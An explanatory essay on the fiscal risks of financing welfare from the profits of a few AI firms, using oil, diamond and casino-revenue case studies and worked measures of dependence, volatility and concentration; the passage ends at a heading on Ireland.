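# Paying for welfare out of the profits of a few AI firms: how the money can fail and how to guard against it

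## What it means to pay for welfare out of AI revenue

Rich states pay for pensions, health care and cash benefits mainly by taxing what people earn and buy. Politicians and AI companies now propose also using money from the firms that build artificial intelligence and from the chip makers and data-centre owners that supply them. The state can collect this AI revenue through a tax on profits, a levy on sales, or returns on publicly owned shares.

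Someone who qualifies for a benefit at thirty will plan around it and may still need it at eighty. The AI profits that pay for it can disappear from one budget to the next, even if they looked permanent, because competitors can undercut the firms within months and customers can cancel. A government that ties the benefit to these profits needs a plan, before the first payment, for a year when the money does not arrive.

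In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly wants an AI Horizon Fund, funded by technology firms, to support workers and infrastructure. OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders have also made proposals, and South Korea already has a windfall to spend from taxes on its chip makers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of this debate, says that a tax on the sector would give AI regulators "a steady source of revenue". That may be roughly true for a regulator's modest budget, but anyone designing a pension system around such a tax would have to prove that the revenue is steady.

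### Why governments are looking for a new tax base

Social security contributions made up 25.5 per cent of the average OECD member's tax revenue in 2023, and personal income tax 23.7 per cent, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), which covers 38 mostly rich countries. Value-added tax and other taxes on consumption brought in about 31 per cent, and corporate income tax only 11.9 per cent. The United States relies more on taxing wages. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024, according to RAND's *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). Investors and business owners pay some of that, so the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, put the share that comes from labour alone at about three quarters.

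If machines take over work that people now do for wages, the largest part of this base shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive how far. Let α be the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε a number for how strongly people cut their hours when tax takes more of their pay. The most that any tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is then

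(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Today α is about a third. With ε at 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the ceiling is half of national output, far more than any state needs from wages. At α = 0.8 the ceiling drops to 18 per cent, and the government would have to tax wages at 91 per cent to reach it. The average OECD state collects about 34 per cent of output in all taxes. The formula gives shares of output, so a very rich automated economy might still pay more in total wages than today's does, and the tax on them might hold up in money terms while shrinking relative to the rest of the economy.

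Korinek and Lockwood advise relying on consumption taxes at this stage, since people who live on dividends still have to buy things. They then describe a later stage in which consumption taxes fail too. A few owners who already have all they want to buy reinvest nearly all their returns in data centres and power plants, and AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output. Little of this involves sales to human consumers, so a consumption tax raises less and less, and the state would have to tax the AI capital itself. The first stage is closer to an extrapolation, while the second is hypothetical, as the two economists say.

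If wages displaced by AI become profits, the state can still tax them, but at a lower rate. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the top US rates as 37 per cent on labour income, 21 per cent on corporate profit and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains. Much capital also sits in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that shelter it from tax. Price and Suresh estimate that Congress would have to roughly double corporate tax rates to match those on labour. For the statutory rate, that means something over 40 per cent. Their estimate also assumes that AI firms have enough market power to keep the displaced wages as profit. If many firms sell AI at about the cost of running it, prices and profits fall, and corporate tax revenue falls along with revenue from taxes on wages.

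AI need not make the state poorer. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) finds that rapid AI growth would add up to $216 billion to US federal revenue by 2030, a gain of about 3 per cent. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks thirty years ahead. In its most disruptive scenario, the extra growth cuts federal debt by 49 per cent of national output even though all the new income goes to capital. The cut would be 94 per cent if labour shared in that income. The milder first scenario matters more for anyone planning a new benefit. Debt falls by 39 points, of which 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy and only 2 from higher revenue relative to output. A government that spent the growth on welfare would therefore lose most of this reduction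 in debt.

Other simulations give worse results. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, models an average OECD country, whose AI suppliers are probably foreign, and puts ten-year revenue between roughly flat and 15 per cent lower. Including support for displaced workers, the worst case is 28 per cent lower. Some economists doubt that AI will erode the wage base at all. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, and advises against rebuilding the tax system around a fall in wages. Published figures are so far consistent with that view, with the OECD (2025) reporting that personal income tax revenue rose in 28 of 36 member countries in 2024. Since the erosion of the wage base is a forecast, a good scheme must be able to survive the forecast being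 wrong.

### From a subscription to a household's payment

Suppose an insurance company pays $100 for an AI service that drafts its letters. The money goes to the firm that built the model. That firm pays a cloud owner for computing, and the cloud owner has bought its machines from a chip maker. Each of these three firms may earn a profit, and the state has some claim on it. The state puts the money it collects into its budget, and parliament allocates part of it to households.

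In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) assumes that running costs use up 60 per cent of AI revenue and puts the effective US federal tax on corporate profit at 14.5 per cent. On those figures, the insurer's $100 yields $5.80 of public money. If the state took a third of the profit, it would get about $13. Nayebi also calculates how productive AI would have to be to finance a transfer of 11 per cent of national output, about $12,000 a year for each American adult. At the present tax rate, it would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation on the same tasks. If the state took a third of the profit, the figure would be 3.2 times. Much of the $60 spent on running costs is income for the cloud owner and the chip maker, whose profits will also be taxed, though not necessarily in the insurer's country.

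The flow of money can fail at any step, starting with the customer. Users can cancel, switch to a cheaper supplier, or start getting for free what they used to pay for. In the last case they are better off, but the state collects nothing from their gain. Ieong and colleagues count this among the main leaks.

A firm that builds AI models may have sales but no profit. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* points out that a wage is taxable from the start, whereas the same value produced by a machine is taxable only as profit, after deductions and write-offs. A very large firm can therefore owe very little tax if it spends everything it earns on new data centres.

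For any country that imports its AI, this funding is most likely to fail because profits can be moved abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a host country in which a foreign multinational runs the AI systems, charges its local business a tax-deductible licence fee, and books the profit abroad. The host's corporate tax then brings in almost nothing. A levy on the AI firm's revenue inside the country still collects 3.7 per cent of output, because it applies to sales to local customers, wherever the profit is booked.

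Money that reaches the treasury can still fail to support the benefit. A finance minister who mistakes a boom year for a normal one will commit all of it. The revenue may also be too small. Dynan and colleagues put the cost of paying every American $15,000 a year at more than $5 trillion, nearly all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Iselin and Nunn's $216 billion, the gain from all taxes in a fast-growth scenario, would come to about $650 a person with nothing set aside for a bad year.

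### Terms for the money and the funds

In economics, rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business. If the only café in a departure lounge charges double for a sandwich but would stay open at the ordinary price, the difference is rent. The state can therefore tax away a large part of a firm's rent without driving the firm out. Korinek and Lockwood list unique datasets and monopoly profits among the likely sources of rent in AI. They also warn that a high profit after years of losses may be the reward for a risky investment, and that taxing it as rent will discourage the next such investment.

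A windfall is revenue well above its long-run trend that may not last, such as an ice-cream seller's takings in a heatwave. She would be rash to lease a second shop on the basis of those takings.

Volatility is how much revenue swings from year to year. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A waiter whose tips alternate between $60 and $140 a week averages $100 with a standard deviation of $40, so his coefficient is 0.4. A colleague who gets $100 in tips every week has a coefficient of zero.

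Concentration is how much of the revenue comes from a few payers. The Herfindahl index measures it by adding up the squares of every payer's share. A translator's income scores 1 if it all comes from one client and 0.1 if it comes equally from ten.

A stabilisation fund is a reserve that a government fills in good years and draws down in bad ones to keep spending steady. A savings fund is meant to last indefinitely, so the government spends only the investment return.

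### Swings, few payers and a final end

People mix up three dangers when they discuss these schemes: the revenue can swing, come from only a few payers, or end for good. Ordinary taxes show that these dangers are separate. Thousands of buyers pay tax on house sales, but the revenue collapses whenever the property market does, then recovers. A town with one paper mill may receive the same amount of tax every year for decades, until the owner closes the mill. Fuel duty comes from millions of drivers and hardly changes from year to year, but it will dwindle as they switch to electric cars.

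A remedy for one danger may not work against another. Suppose a government receives 100 a year from AI firms, spends all of it on a benefit, and holds a reserve of 150. If receipts halve for two years, the reserve covers the shortfall with 50 left over. If they halve permanently, the reserve runs out after three years and the government is still short 50 a year. Receipts in the first year are the same in both cases, so the government can't use them to tell whether the fall is temporary.

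Adding payers also has limits. A state that taxes a chip maker and a cloud owner as well as its model firm has three payers, but all three depend on the same customers' spending on AI.

Funding welfare from AI revenue provides some insurance, which Korinek and Lockwood give as an argument for public shareholdings. If AI stalls, the shares return little, but people keep their jobs and go on paying tax on their wages. If AI transforms the economy, the public owns part of the gain. This insurance fails in the case Price and Suresh describe, where AI replaces workers and is also cheap. Wages and profits both fall, so more households need the benefit just as its funding disappears.

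### How far the comparison with oil holds

Much of the evidence on governments that depend on a few rich payers comes from oil states, so it matters how closely AI resembles oil. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that advanced AI resembles oil more than it resembles the steam engine or the computer, because it takes immense capital to develop, a handful of firms and states control it, and the income does not depend on a large workforce. A government with such an income has less reason to invest in its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that a state which no longer needs its citizens' taxes also loses one of the main pressures to answer to them.

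The comparison with oil is weaker when it comes to bargaining. An oil deposit can't be moved, so a company that wants it must come to terms with the government that controls the land. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that AI companies instead approach governments as sellers of a resource that any country can supposedly "grow" at home. A host government has no deposit to withhold. AI firms can also move what they own. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, that these firms can transfer intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Data centres are harder to move once built, and customers hardly move, which is why Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where people use the AI.

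AI cannot run out as oil can, as Drago and Laine write, but the profit from it can still shrink. In Nayebi's model, pure profit as a share of the sector's output equals the Herfindahl index of the firms' market shares divided by the elasticity of demand (how strongly buyers respond to price). With an elasticity of 1, four equal firms keep a quarter of output as pure profit, and twenty keep a twentieth. The competition that makes AI cheaper for everyone thus reduces the profit available to pay for welfare. Oil prices collapse too, but low prices shut wells and delay new ones, and the resulting shortage eventually brings the price back up. When the price of an AI service falls because rivals have learned to build the same thing, nothing comparable pushes it back up.

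## What happened to states that lived on one source of money

Oil prices do recover after a crash, but the recovery can take longer than a government can wait. *A Crude Shock*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Grigoli, Herman and Swiston (2017), shows that the price fell at the end of 1985 and, apart from a brief spike in 1990, stayed below its long-run real average until 2004. During those eighteen years, governments that relied on oil still owed their nurses and pensioners the same amount every month.

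### How a fall in revenue reaches households

Iraq lost much of its oil revenue in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which it ships most of its oil. Oil brings in 90 per cent of the government's revenue, and the government spends about $6.5 billion a month on salaries, pensions and welfare, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iraq delays public salaries as Strait of Hormuz blockade cuts oil revenue*. Exports fell from 100 million barrels in February to about 32 million a month in May and June. The high world price helped less than it might have, because Iraq had to offer discounts of nearly $30 a barrel to get buyers to risk sending tankers.

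Governments with savings usually spend those first, but Iraq's Finance Ministry drew on the central bank instead, in effect borrowing newly created dinars. Kurdistan24's *Iraq's Domestic Debt Surpasses 113 Trillion Dinars* (2026) reports that domestic debt rose by nearly 23 trillion dinars in the first eight months of the year and passed 113 trillion. The increase was worth about $17 billion at the official exchange rate of the time, which would cover less than three months of salaries, pensions and welfare. The central bank held $81.5 billion in foreign currency in August, but it needs that money to back the dinar and pay for imports, so a country can have a large reserve and still fail to pay salaries on time.

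When borrowing falls short, the state pays late. By early August many public employees had not received their July salaries. A senior official said "We will pay whenever we have cash", and the ministry considered paying salaries every 45 days. That would mean eight paydays a year instead of twelve, cutting annual pay by about a third without changing anyone's official salary. Contractors, pensioners and welfare recipients also live mainly on government payments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq's Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* (2026), so their shopkeepers and landlords have to wait too.

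Next, the government devalues the currency. In October Iraq's central bank moved the official rate from about 1,320 dinars to the dollar to 1,520, according to Al-Monitor's *Iraq devalues dinar 13% as Hormuz disruption hits oil revenue* (2026). Oil sells in dollars, so each barrel now brought the treasury 15 per cent more dinars to pay salaries with, while a salary of a million dinars fell in value from about $758 to $658. The change in effect trims the state's payroll at the risk of a political backlash, as Van Heuvelen (2026) writes in *Iraq devalues currency as 2027 budget highlights fiscal squeeze*. Pensioners feel the cut over the following months as imported food and medicine become more expensive, and parliament doesn't have to vote for it. A government has to cut benefits openly only if all these measures are still not enough.

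Saudi Arabia also lost export volume in the war, but higher prices largely made up for this at first. By 1 October revenue was running above prewar estimates, though spending was set to rise even faster, as Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*. In the third quarter, however, oil revenue fell by 23 per cent and the government ran a deficit of 84 billion riyals, according to Akhbaar24's *ميزانية الربع الثالث* (in Arabic). MEED's *Saudi nine-month deficit overshoots 2026 budget* (2026) reports that after nine months the deficit already exceeded the full-year plan by 79 billion riyals. Unlike Iraq, the kingdom had substantial non-oil revenue, which rose by 20 per cent in the quarter and overtook oil revenue for the first time since 2020, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Growth in Non-Oil Revenue Bolsters Saudi Budget Resilience* (2026).

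In April the IMF (2026) assumed in its main scenario that trade and energy production would return to normal by the middle of the year. By October it had cut its 2026 forecast for the Gulf economies by 6.8 points and expected them to shrink by 4.8 per cent, according to Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026). It still expected a sharp recovery in 2027 if the fighting ends. That recovery may not restore the old income, because the war is also speeding up the world's switch to electricity. The Gulf states are now under pressure to spend the reserves they had meant for life after oil on getting through the war, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026).

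### The oil-price collapse of 2014 to 2016

A barrel of oil cost more than $100 in July 2014 and less than half that six months later. The price climbed back to about $60 by June 2015, then fell to just over $30 in February 2016. The yearly averages, which matter more to a budget, were $96 in 2014, $51 in 2015 and $43 in 2016.

The 2014 fall in the oil price began much like the crash of 2008, when the price fell by 70 per cent in seven months, from nearly $140 to just over $40. By the end of 2009 it had almost doubled again. Governments that spent their savings while they waited for the price to recover were therefore right to do so in 2009, but the same policy was a mistake in 2015. Grigoli and colleagues do find one early sign that the later fall would last, in the futures market, where traders agree prices for oil to be delivered months or years later. In September 2014 futures prices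 fell for every delivery date, so traders did not expect the old price to return soon.

The collapse in oil prices cost the oil exporters of the Middle East and North Africa $360 billion in 2015, a sixth of their output, according to *$30 a Barrel* (2016) by Ahmed, then head of the IMF's department for the region. These governments typically took more than three quarters of their revenue from oil, and half of them ran deficits above 10 per cent of output that year. To balance their budgets they would have had to cut spending by about a third or, in some countries, increase other revenue several-fold. They were so exposed partly because they had raised spending on wages, administration and security during the boom, until some needed oil at nearly $100 a barrel to break even.

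Most of the oil exporters drew on savings first, then cut spending sharply once they saw that the oil price would stay low, according to the IMF's *Oil Exporters Learn to Live with Cheaper Oil* (2016). Saudi Arabia planned to spend 14 per cent less in 2016 and raised energy prices. The United Arab Emirates ended fuel subsidies, Qatar raised water and electricity charges, and Algeria froze public hiring. The hiring freeze spared people who already had government jobs but hurt those about to leave school. The oil states had been the region's employers of first resort, and Ahmed expected its national workforce to grow by some 10 million in five years. The Gulf states also planned a value-added tax, which helps to explain why Saudi Arabia had so much non-oil revenue to fall back on in 2026.

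Some oil exporters came through the same price fall far better than others, and Grigoli and colleagues tried to find out why. For 26 countries whose oil exports exceeded 8 per cent of output, they compared output in 2016 with the level IMF staff had forecast in autumn 2014. On average, output was 8 per cent below the forecast. Kuwait and Norway were close to the forecast, while Venezuela and Nigeria fell short by more than 15 per cent. The shortfalls were generally larger in 2016 than in 2015, so the damage was still growing in the second year.

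Five features that countries had in 2013 went with a smaller shortfall, and together they account for 58 per cent of the differences in shortfall between countries.

| Position in 2013 | Gain in 2016 output, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Floating rather than fixed exchange rate | nearly 6 |
| Steady rather than erratic inflation in the past | 1.9 |
| Non-oil exports of 17.8 rather than 7.7 per cent of output | 1.5 |
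| Currency reserves at 197 rather than 83 per cent of the IMF's benchmark | 0.8 |
| Government assets exceeding debts by 154 per cent of revenue, rather than net debt of 102 per cent | 0.5 |

The exchange rate makes by far the largest difference, which is a problem for people living on benefits. A falling currency brings the treasury more local money and keeps exporters in business, partly by making every fixed payment worth less, as Iraqi pensioners found. Reserves have a small effect compared with the average shortfall of 8 per cent. But the study measures national output, and a government could keep paying every pension through a deep recession without changing output much.

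Among countries that exported a lot of oil, those that depended more on it did not lose more output than the others. The study's main sample included only such countries, so it does not show that depending on one source is safe. Budgets determine whether a benefit survives, and the World Bank's *Oil exporters after 2014-16 price collapse need deeper reforms* finds that budgets generally fared better where governments depended less on oil revenue.

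In a 2009 paper on volatility and natural resources, Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke compared many countries over a longer period. They found that countries with more volatile output grew more slowly, and that for resource exporters this loss outweighed the direct gain from the resource. Grigoli and colleagues cite them for the explanation that politicians find it hard to resist pressure to spend during a boom, so they have to cut spending when revenue falls and the economy is weakest. Badly governed countries also tend to have volatile output, so comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of bad governance from those of volatility.

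### Venezuela: a fund without deposits

Venezuela exports little besides oil, so it had a sensible rule that the government was to pay any oil income above the average of the previous five years into a stabilisation fund called FIEM (Caracas Chronicles, *A Parallel Universe Where FIEM Wasn't Gutted*, 2015). The fund held $6.2 billion in 2001 (Backer, 2014) but only $728 million by November 2005 (Caracas Chronicles, *The Tragically Forgotten FIEM*, 2005). Caracas Chronicles is a blog hostile to Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, but its figures fit with those from elsewhere.

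Some of that withdrawal may have been a proper use of the fund. Political turmoil and an oil strike shook the country, and output per head fell by 19 per cent between 2001 and 2002, according to *The History of Venezuela*. But Chávez admitted in 2002 to diverting $1.4 billion meant for the fund. The most important failure came later, in good years. In 2005 Venezuelan oil sold for $35 to $50 a barrel, a very high price at the time, but the fund's balance hardly moved. That year the government changed the law so that it no longer had to make deposits. By January 2009 the fund could not have covered one week of public spending, according to *FIEM Fatale* (Quico, 2009).

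So Venezuela had almost nothing in its fund when the collapse of 2014 came. Output per head fell by 30 per cent between 2013 and 2016. Restuccia (2018), in *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Venezuela 1960–2016*, finds that the central bank had long created money to cover the state's deficits, most heavily in the last decade of that period. The resulting inflation reduces what households can buy with any benefit fixed in bolívares. Restuccia traces the state's growing need for finance mainly to transfers to loss-making state companies. A full fund would have covered the deficits for a while, but those companies would have gone on losing money.

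### Mongolia: payments that ran ahead of the mines

Mongolia is one of the few developing countries that have promised citizens cash directly from mining revenue. Yeung and Howes (2015), in *Resources-to-Cash*, reconstruct the scheme from budget reports and interviews. It began with an election promise in 2004 of 10,000 tugriks a month, about $8, for every child. Copper and gold prices were rising, and by 2006 the government had created a windfall tax on mining profits and a payment for every child. In the 2008 election, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tugriks, and the other then promised 1.5 million. The larger promise would have cost 65 per cent of that year's national output.

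Then the price of copper crashed. The IMF lent Mongolia $187 million on condition that it end cash payments to people who did not need them. The price recovered within a year, and in February 2010 the government began paying everybody. The payments came to 324 billion tugriks that year, almost twice what the new Human Development Fund received from the mines. In 2011 the fund spent more than two and a half times its mining income. By then each citizen was getting 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17, and people protested whenever a payment was late.

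The government filled the gap with loans and with advance payments from mining companies. In 2012 it took $310 million from a state-owned coal company, which left the company technically insolvent. Public external debt rose from 31 to 48 per cent of output in two years. The fund's own debts, about 6 per cent of output in 2015, explain only part of the rise. The universal payment stopped after June 2012. From October the state paid 20,000 tugriks a month for each child and nothing for adults, so payments to a couple with two children fell from 84,000 tugriks a month to 40,000.

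The payments reduced poverty while they lasted. Yeung and Howes estimate that 34 per cent of Mongolians were poor in 2011 and that 47 per cent would have been without the payments. The cash added 70 per cent to the spending power of the poorest tenth and only 5 per cent to that of the richest, so the poorest also lost most when the payments ended. The estimate assumes that people spent all the money and worked as much as before, so it may overstate the benefit somewhat.

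Mongolia's payment scheme ran out of money in the middle of a boom. Output grew by an average of 13.7 per cent a year from 2011 to 2013, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. Political parties had set the size of the payment by competing for votes, before anyone knew how much the mines would earn.

### Botswana: a cheaper substitute

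Diamonds made Botswana one of the richest countries in its region. They accounted for 80 per cent of its exports and a third of government income, according to Mguni and Hill's *Lab-Grown Gems Are Robbing Botswana of Its Diamond Riches* (Bloomberg, 2025). Factories can now make diamonds and sell them for less than mined ones. Sales at Debswana, the mining company that the government owns jointly with De Beers, nearly halved in 2024, and the company cut production by 40 per cent the next year, according to Your Botswana's *What caused Botswana's public health emergency?* Mguni and Hill report a projected budget deficit of 11 per cent of output for 2025. Construction firms that depended on government contracts laid off workers, and students threatened to boycott lectures.

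Botswana's health service broke down in August 2025. The health ministry owed about $75 million to private clinics and suppliers, according to Semafor. It suspended non-urgent surgery and ran short of bandages and of drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and cancer, according to International IDEA's *Botswana* (2025). On 25 August President Duma Boko declared a public health emergency, put the army in charge of delivering medicines and released about $18.5 million, roughly a quarter of what the ministry owed.

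The fall in diamond income was not the only cause of Botswana's medicine shortage. The United States had been paying for a third of the country's HIV programme and cut its aid in the same year. The Star's *Botswana runs out of essential medicines* (2025) reports Boko's statement that the state was often paying five to ten times too much for medicines. Overpaying on that scale might have caused shortages even with diamond sales at their peak. The loss of income probably caused an already wasteful system to fail, but nobody has published an estimate of how much each cause contributed.

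Of the four cases, Botswana's is the closest to what could happen to AI revenue. Its diamond mines lost customers to cheaper lab-grown diamonds, and those customers may not return even if demand for jewellery recovers. The loss of revenue hurt households even though parliament cut no benefits, because the state stopped paying the firms that supplied the clinics.

### Macau: a reserve worth five years of tax

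Macau, a Chinese city with its own budget, depends on a handful of casino companies. Gaming tax makes up about 70 to 80 per cent of government revenue, according to *Weathering the storm* (Macau Business, 2020). When the pandemic closed the borders in 2020, that tax fell by 73.6 per cent, to 29.8 billion patacas (Tsang, *Gaming tax contracted 73.6% YoY in 2020*, 2021). By 2022 it had fallen to 19.1 billion, 83 per cent below its 2019 level. No oil exporter lost as large a share of its main revenue from the fall in price alone in 2015.

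Macau also kept paying its residents a yearly cash handout, the Wealth Partaking Scheme, in all three years, and paid it early to help people through the slump. In 2021 each permanent resident received 10,000 patacas, about $1,240, at a total cost of 7.2 billion, according to BRITACOM's *Macao China* (2022). The government took 42.6 billion patacas from its reserve in 2020, as the Macao Yearbook records, and another 72.7 billion in 2022. The reserve held 579 billion in 2019, about five years of gaming tax at the old rate. After the withdrawals and an investment loss, it still held 558 billion at the end of 2022, according to SoloAzar's *Macau's fiscal reserves fall 13% to USD 69b in 2022* and the Macao SAR Government.

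The slump also hurt Macau's residents. In a 2022 review, the IMF's directors wrote that the government had steadied jobs and consumption but that the pandemic had still taken a large toll. They also criticised the city's overreliance on gambling.

### What separated Macau from the others

| | Dependence | Fall in income | How the state covered the gap | What people lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Exports little besides oil | Oil price down 55 per cent, 2014 to 2016 | Created money | 30 per cent of output per head, and savings and benefits to inflation |
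| Mongolia | Mining revenue at 28 per cent of output in 2008 | None when the payments ended | Loans and advances from mining firms | The universal payment |
| Botswana | Diamonds a third of government income | Debswana's sales nearly halved in 2024 | Deficit and unpaid suppliers | Medicines and surgery |
| Macau | Gaming tax 70 to 80 per cent of revenue | Gaming tax down 83 per cent, 2019 to 2022 | Reserve | Jobs and trade, but no handout |

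A reserve is surely part of the right answer. Without one, Macau would have had to borrow heavily or make deep cuts by the summer of 2020. Chile's stabilisation fund also worked as intended. The government paid in $18.1 billion in 2007 and 2008 and took out $9.3 billion in 2009, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Market Value* (2025).

But Macau differed from the others in several more ways. Its handout was small, costing about 6 per cent of the gaming tax it had collected in 2019, while Mongolia paid out twice what the mines brought in even during a boom, which no reserve could have sustained. Macau's customers had no substitute and were waiting for the border to open, whereas many of Botswana's had bought a different stone. Macau pegs its currency to the Hong Kong dollar and did not devalue, so the 10,000-pataca handout kept its value abroad. Its casinos operate under government licences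 in the only part of China where casino gambling is legal, which made it easier to build up a huge reserve.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of that many differences. They are also a biased sample, because people remember these states for how they ended and don't notice a state that saved little and was lucky. The 26 countries that Grigoli and colleagues studied are a fairer sample. The better-prepared states did better there too, but the gains were modest and were measured in output. Nobody in this literature has tested across many countries whether a bigger reserve lets a state keep paying benefits. The case for a bigger reserve rests on arithmetic and on examples such as Macau and Chile.

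If gaming tax had stayed at its 2022 level, Macau would have been short by about 94 billion patacas a year. Without spending cuts or investment returns, its 2019 reserve would have covered that gap for a little over six years. That is a long time to retrain workers, find other taxes and gradually reduce a handout, and it would have helped Botswana. But it is much shorter than the eighteen years that oil exporters waited after 1986.

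## Measuring how much a budget depends on a few AI firms

Macau's officials could see from one line of the accounts how much their budget depended on a handful of casino companies, because those companies paid a tax that applied to nobody else. AI revenue will rarely be so easy to identify. Some of it may come through a special levy, but much of it will be mixed with revenue from the rest of the economy in corporation tax, income tax and property tax. A finance ministry has to separate out the AI revenue before it can measure its exposure.

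### The measures, worked through on one example

Take a state whose other taxes bring in a steady 70 billion a year and which also collects AI revenue. Its first eight years look like this, in billions:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| All revenue | 90 | 100 | 115 | 120 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 115 |
| AI share, per cent | 22 | 30 | 39 | 42 | 18 | 13 | 26 | 39 |

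The share of the budget that comes from AI is

s = A / B,

where A is AI revenue and B is all revenue. A minister who asks for this figure in year 6 will hear 13 per cent and may conclude that the state hardly depends on AI, although the tax system is the same as in year 4. An average over good and bad years is a better guide. AI revenue averages 30 and the whole budget 100, so s is 0.30.

Concentration comes next. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the payers' shares of AI revenue, the Herfindahl index is

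H = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

In year 4, three firms pay 25, 15 and 10 billion of the 50 billion. Their shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the squares of those shares add up to an index of 0.38. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 2.6, the number of equal payers at which the payments would be just as concentrated.

For volatility, the coefficient of variation is

v = σ / m,

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation. To find σ, take the distance of each year's AI revenue from the mean of 30, square the eight distances, average the squares (200) and take the square root, which is about 14. Then v is 14 / 30, or 0.47.

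If other revenue holds steady, the effect on the whole budget is s × v. Here that is 0.30 × 0.47, or 0.14, so total revenue typically lies about 14 per cent above or below its average. If a state's AI revenue were equally erratic but made up only 5 per cent of the total, the swings would be little more than 2 per cent, which most treasuries could cover with ordinary borrowing.

The loss in a bad year can be larger than the typical swing. Between years 4 and 5, the state's total revenue falls 29 per cent, from 120 to 85, because AI revenue drops from its peak to well below its average in one year.

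Other taxes also move in real life. If σ_A and σ_O are the standard deviations of AI revenue and other revenue, and ρ is the correlation between them (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move in step), the standard deviation of the total is

√(σ_A² + σ_O² + 2ρσ_Aσ_O).

Suppose revenue from the other taxes has a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or 3.5 billion. If its swings are unrelated to AI revenue, the standard deviation of the budget rises only from 14.1 to 14.6 billion. If the two move in step, it rises to 17.6 billion. Whether the other taxes follow AI revenue therefore matters more than how much they vary.

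### Dependence that sits in other taxes

Revenue from several ordinary taxes is likely to follow the AI industry's fortunes quite closely, because it depends on the belief that AI will go on earning more. AI firms pay many engineers partly in shares or share options, so the income tax on their pay rises and falls with the share price, as it did in California during earlier technology booms. Investors who sell at a profit owe capital gains tax. Data centres pay property tax, and the firms that supply chips, cooling and electricity pay tax on their profits.

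To find the hidden dependence, a ministry can go through the budget tax by tax and estimate the amount, T, that comes from AI firms, their staff, their shareholders and their suppliers. Each amount needs a weight, b, which is the percentage by which it would fall if AI revenue fell by 1 per cent. The hidden dependence is the sum of b × T for all these amounts, divided by the whole budget. In the example, suppose 20 of the other 70 billion comes from AI staff and suppliers and has a weight of 0.5. Average dependence then rises from 30 to 40 per cent. When AI revenue drops by 70 per cent after year 4, this 20 billion drops by 35 per cent, and the state loses 42 billion instead of 35.

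The weights are harder to estimate than the amounts, which can come from tax records. Cronin (2026), in *More than corporation tax*, added up what foreign-owned firms in manufacturing, technology and finance pay the Irish state. In 2024 they paid over €19 billion in corporation tax and over €13 billion more in payroll taxes and value-added tax, so a count of corporation tax alone would have missed two-fifths of the money. Their share of all tax and social insurance rose from 16 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2024. Cronin expects the payroll taxes and value-added tax to be less volatile than the corporation tax, since a firm can't quickly move a factory and its workforce. That argues for giving those two taxes a weight well below 1, though the weight would be higher for payroll taxes on staff who receive much of their pay in shares.

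Official sector labels can also mislead. Irish statistics attribute about 70 per cent of corporation tax to three sectors, one of them finance. But many technology and drug companies manage their cash through subsidiaries outside their main business, so some of their tax can be counted under another sector. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's independent budget watchdog, estimates that information technology and manufacturing account for almost 90 per cent of the corporation tax American multinationals have paid in Ireland since 2016, according to The Irish Times' *Corporation tax receipts even more concentrated around tech and manufacturing* (2025).

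A cruder way to watch for dependence is to compare types of tax. Finis Nostri's *Intelligence Curse Index* takes corporate tax as a percentage of all tax and subtracts the percentages for income tax and payroll tax, on the reasoning that a state dependent on AI would get more of its tax from companies and less from workers. In the United States this index would have risen by about seven points in 2023, before any change in payroll tax, because income tax fell from 45.3 to 39.9 per cent of the total while corporate tax rose from 6.5 to 8.3. These shifts came from a fall in share prices in 2022, which reduced capital gains, and a new minimum tax on companies, rather than from AI. Finis Nostri does not expect the index to show an effect of AI this early. Even later, the index would count the tax on an engineer's share options as a tax on work. Tracing tax revenue to the firms it comes from avoids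 this problem.

### Ireland: 84,591 taxpayers and three that matter

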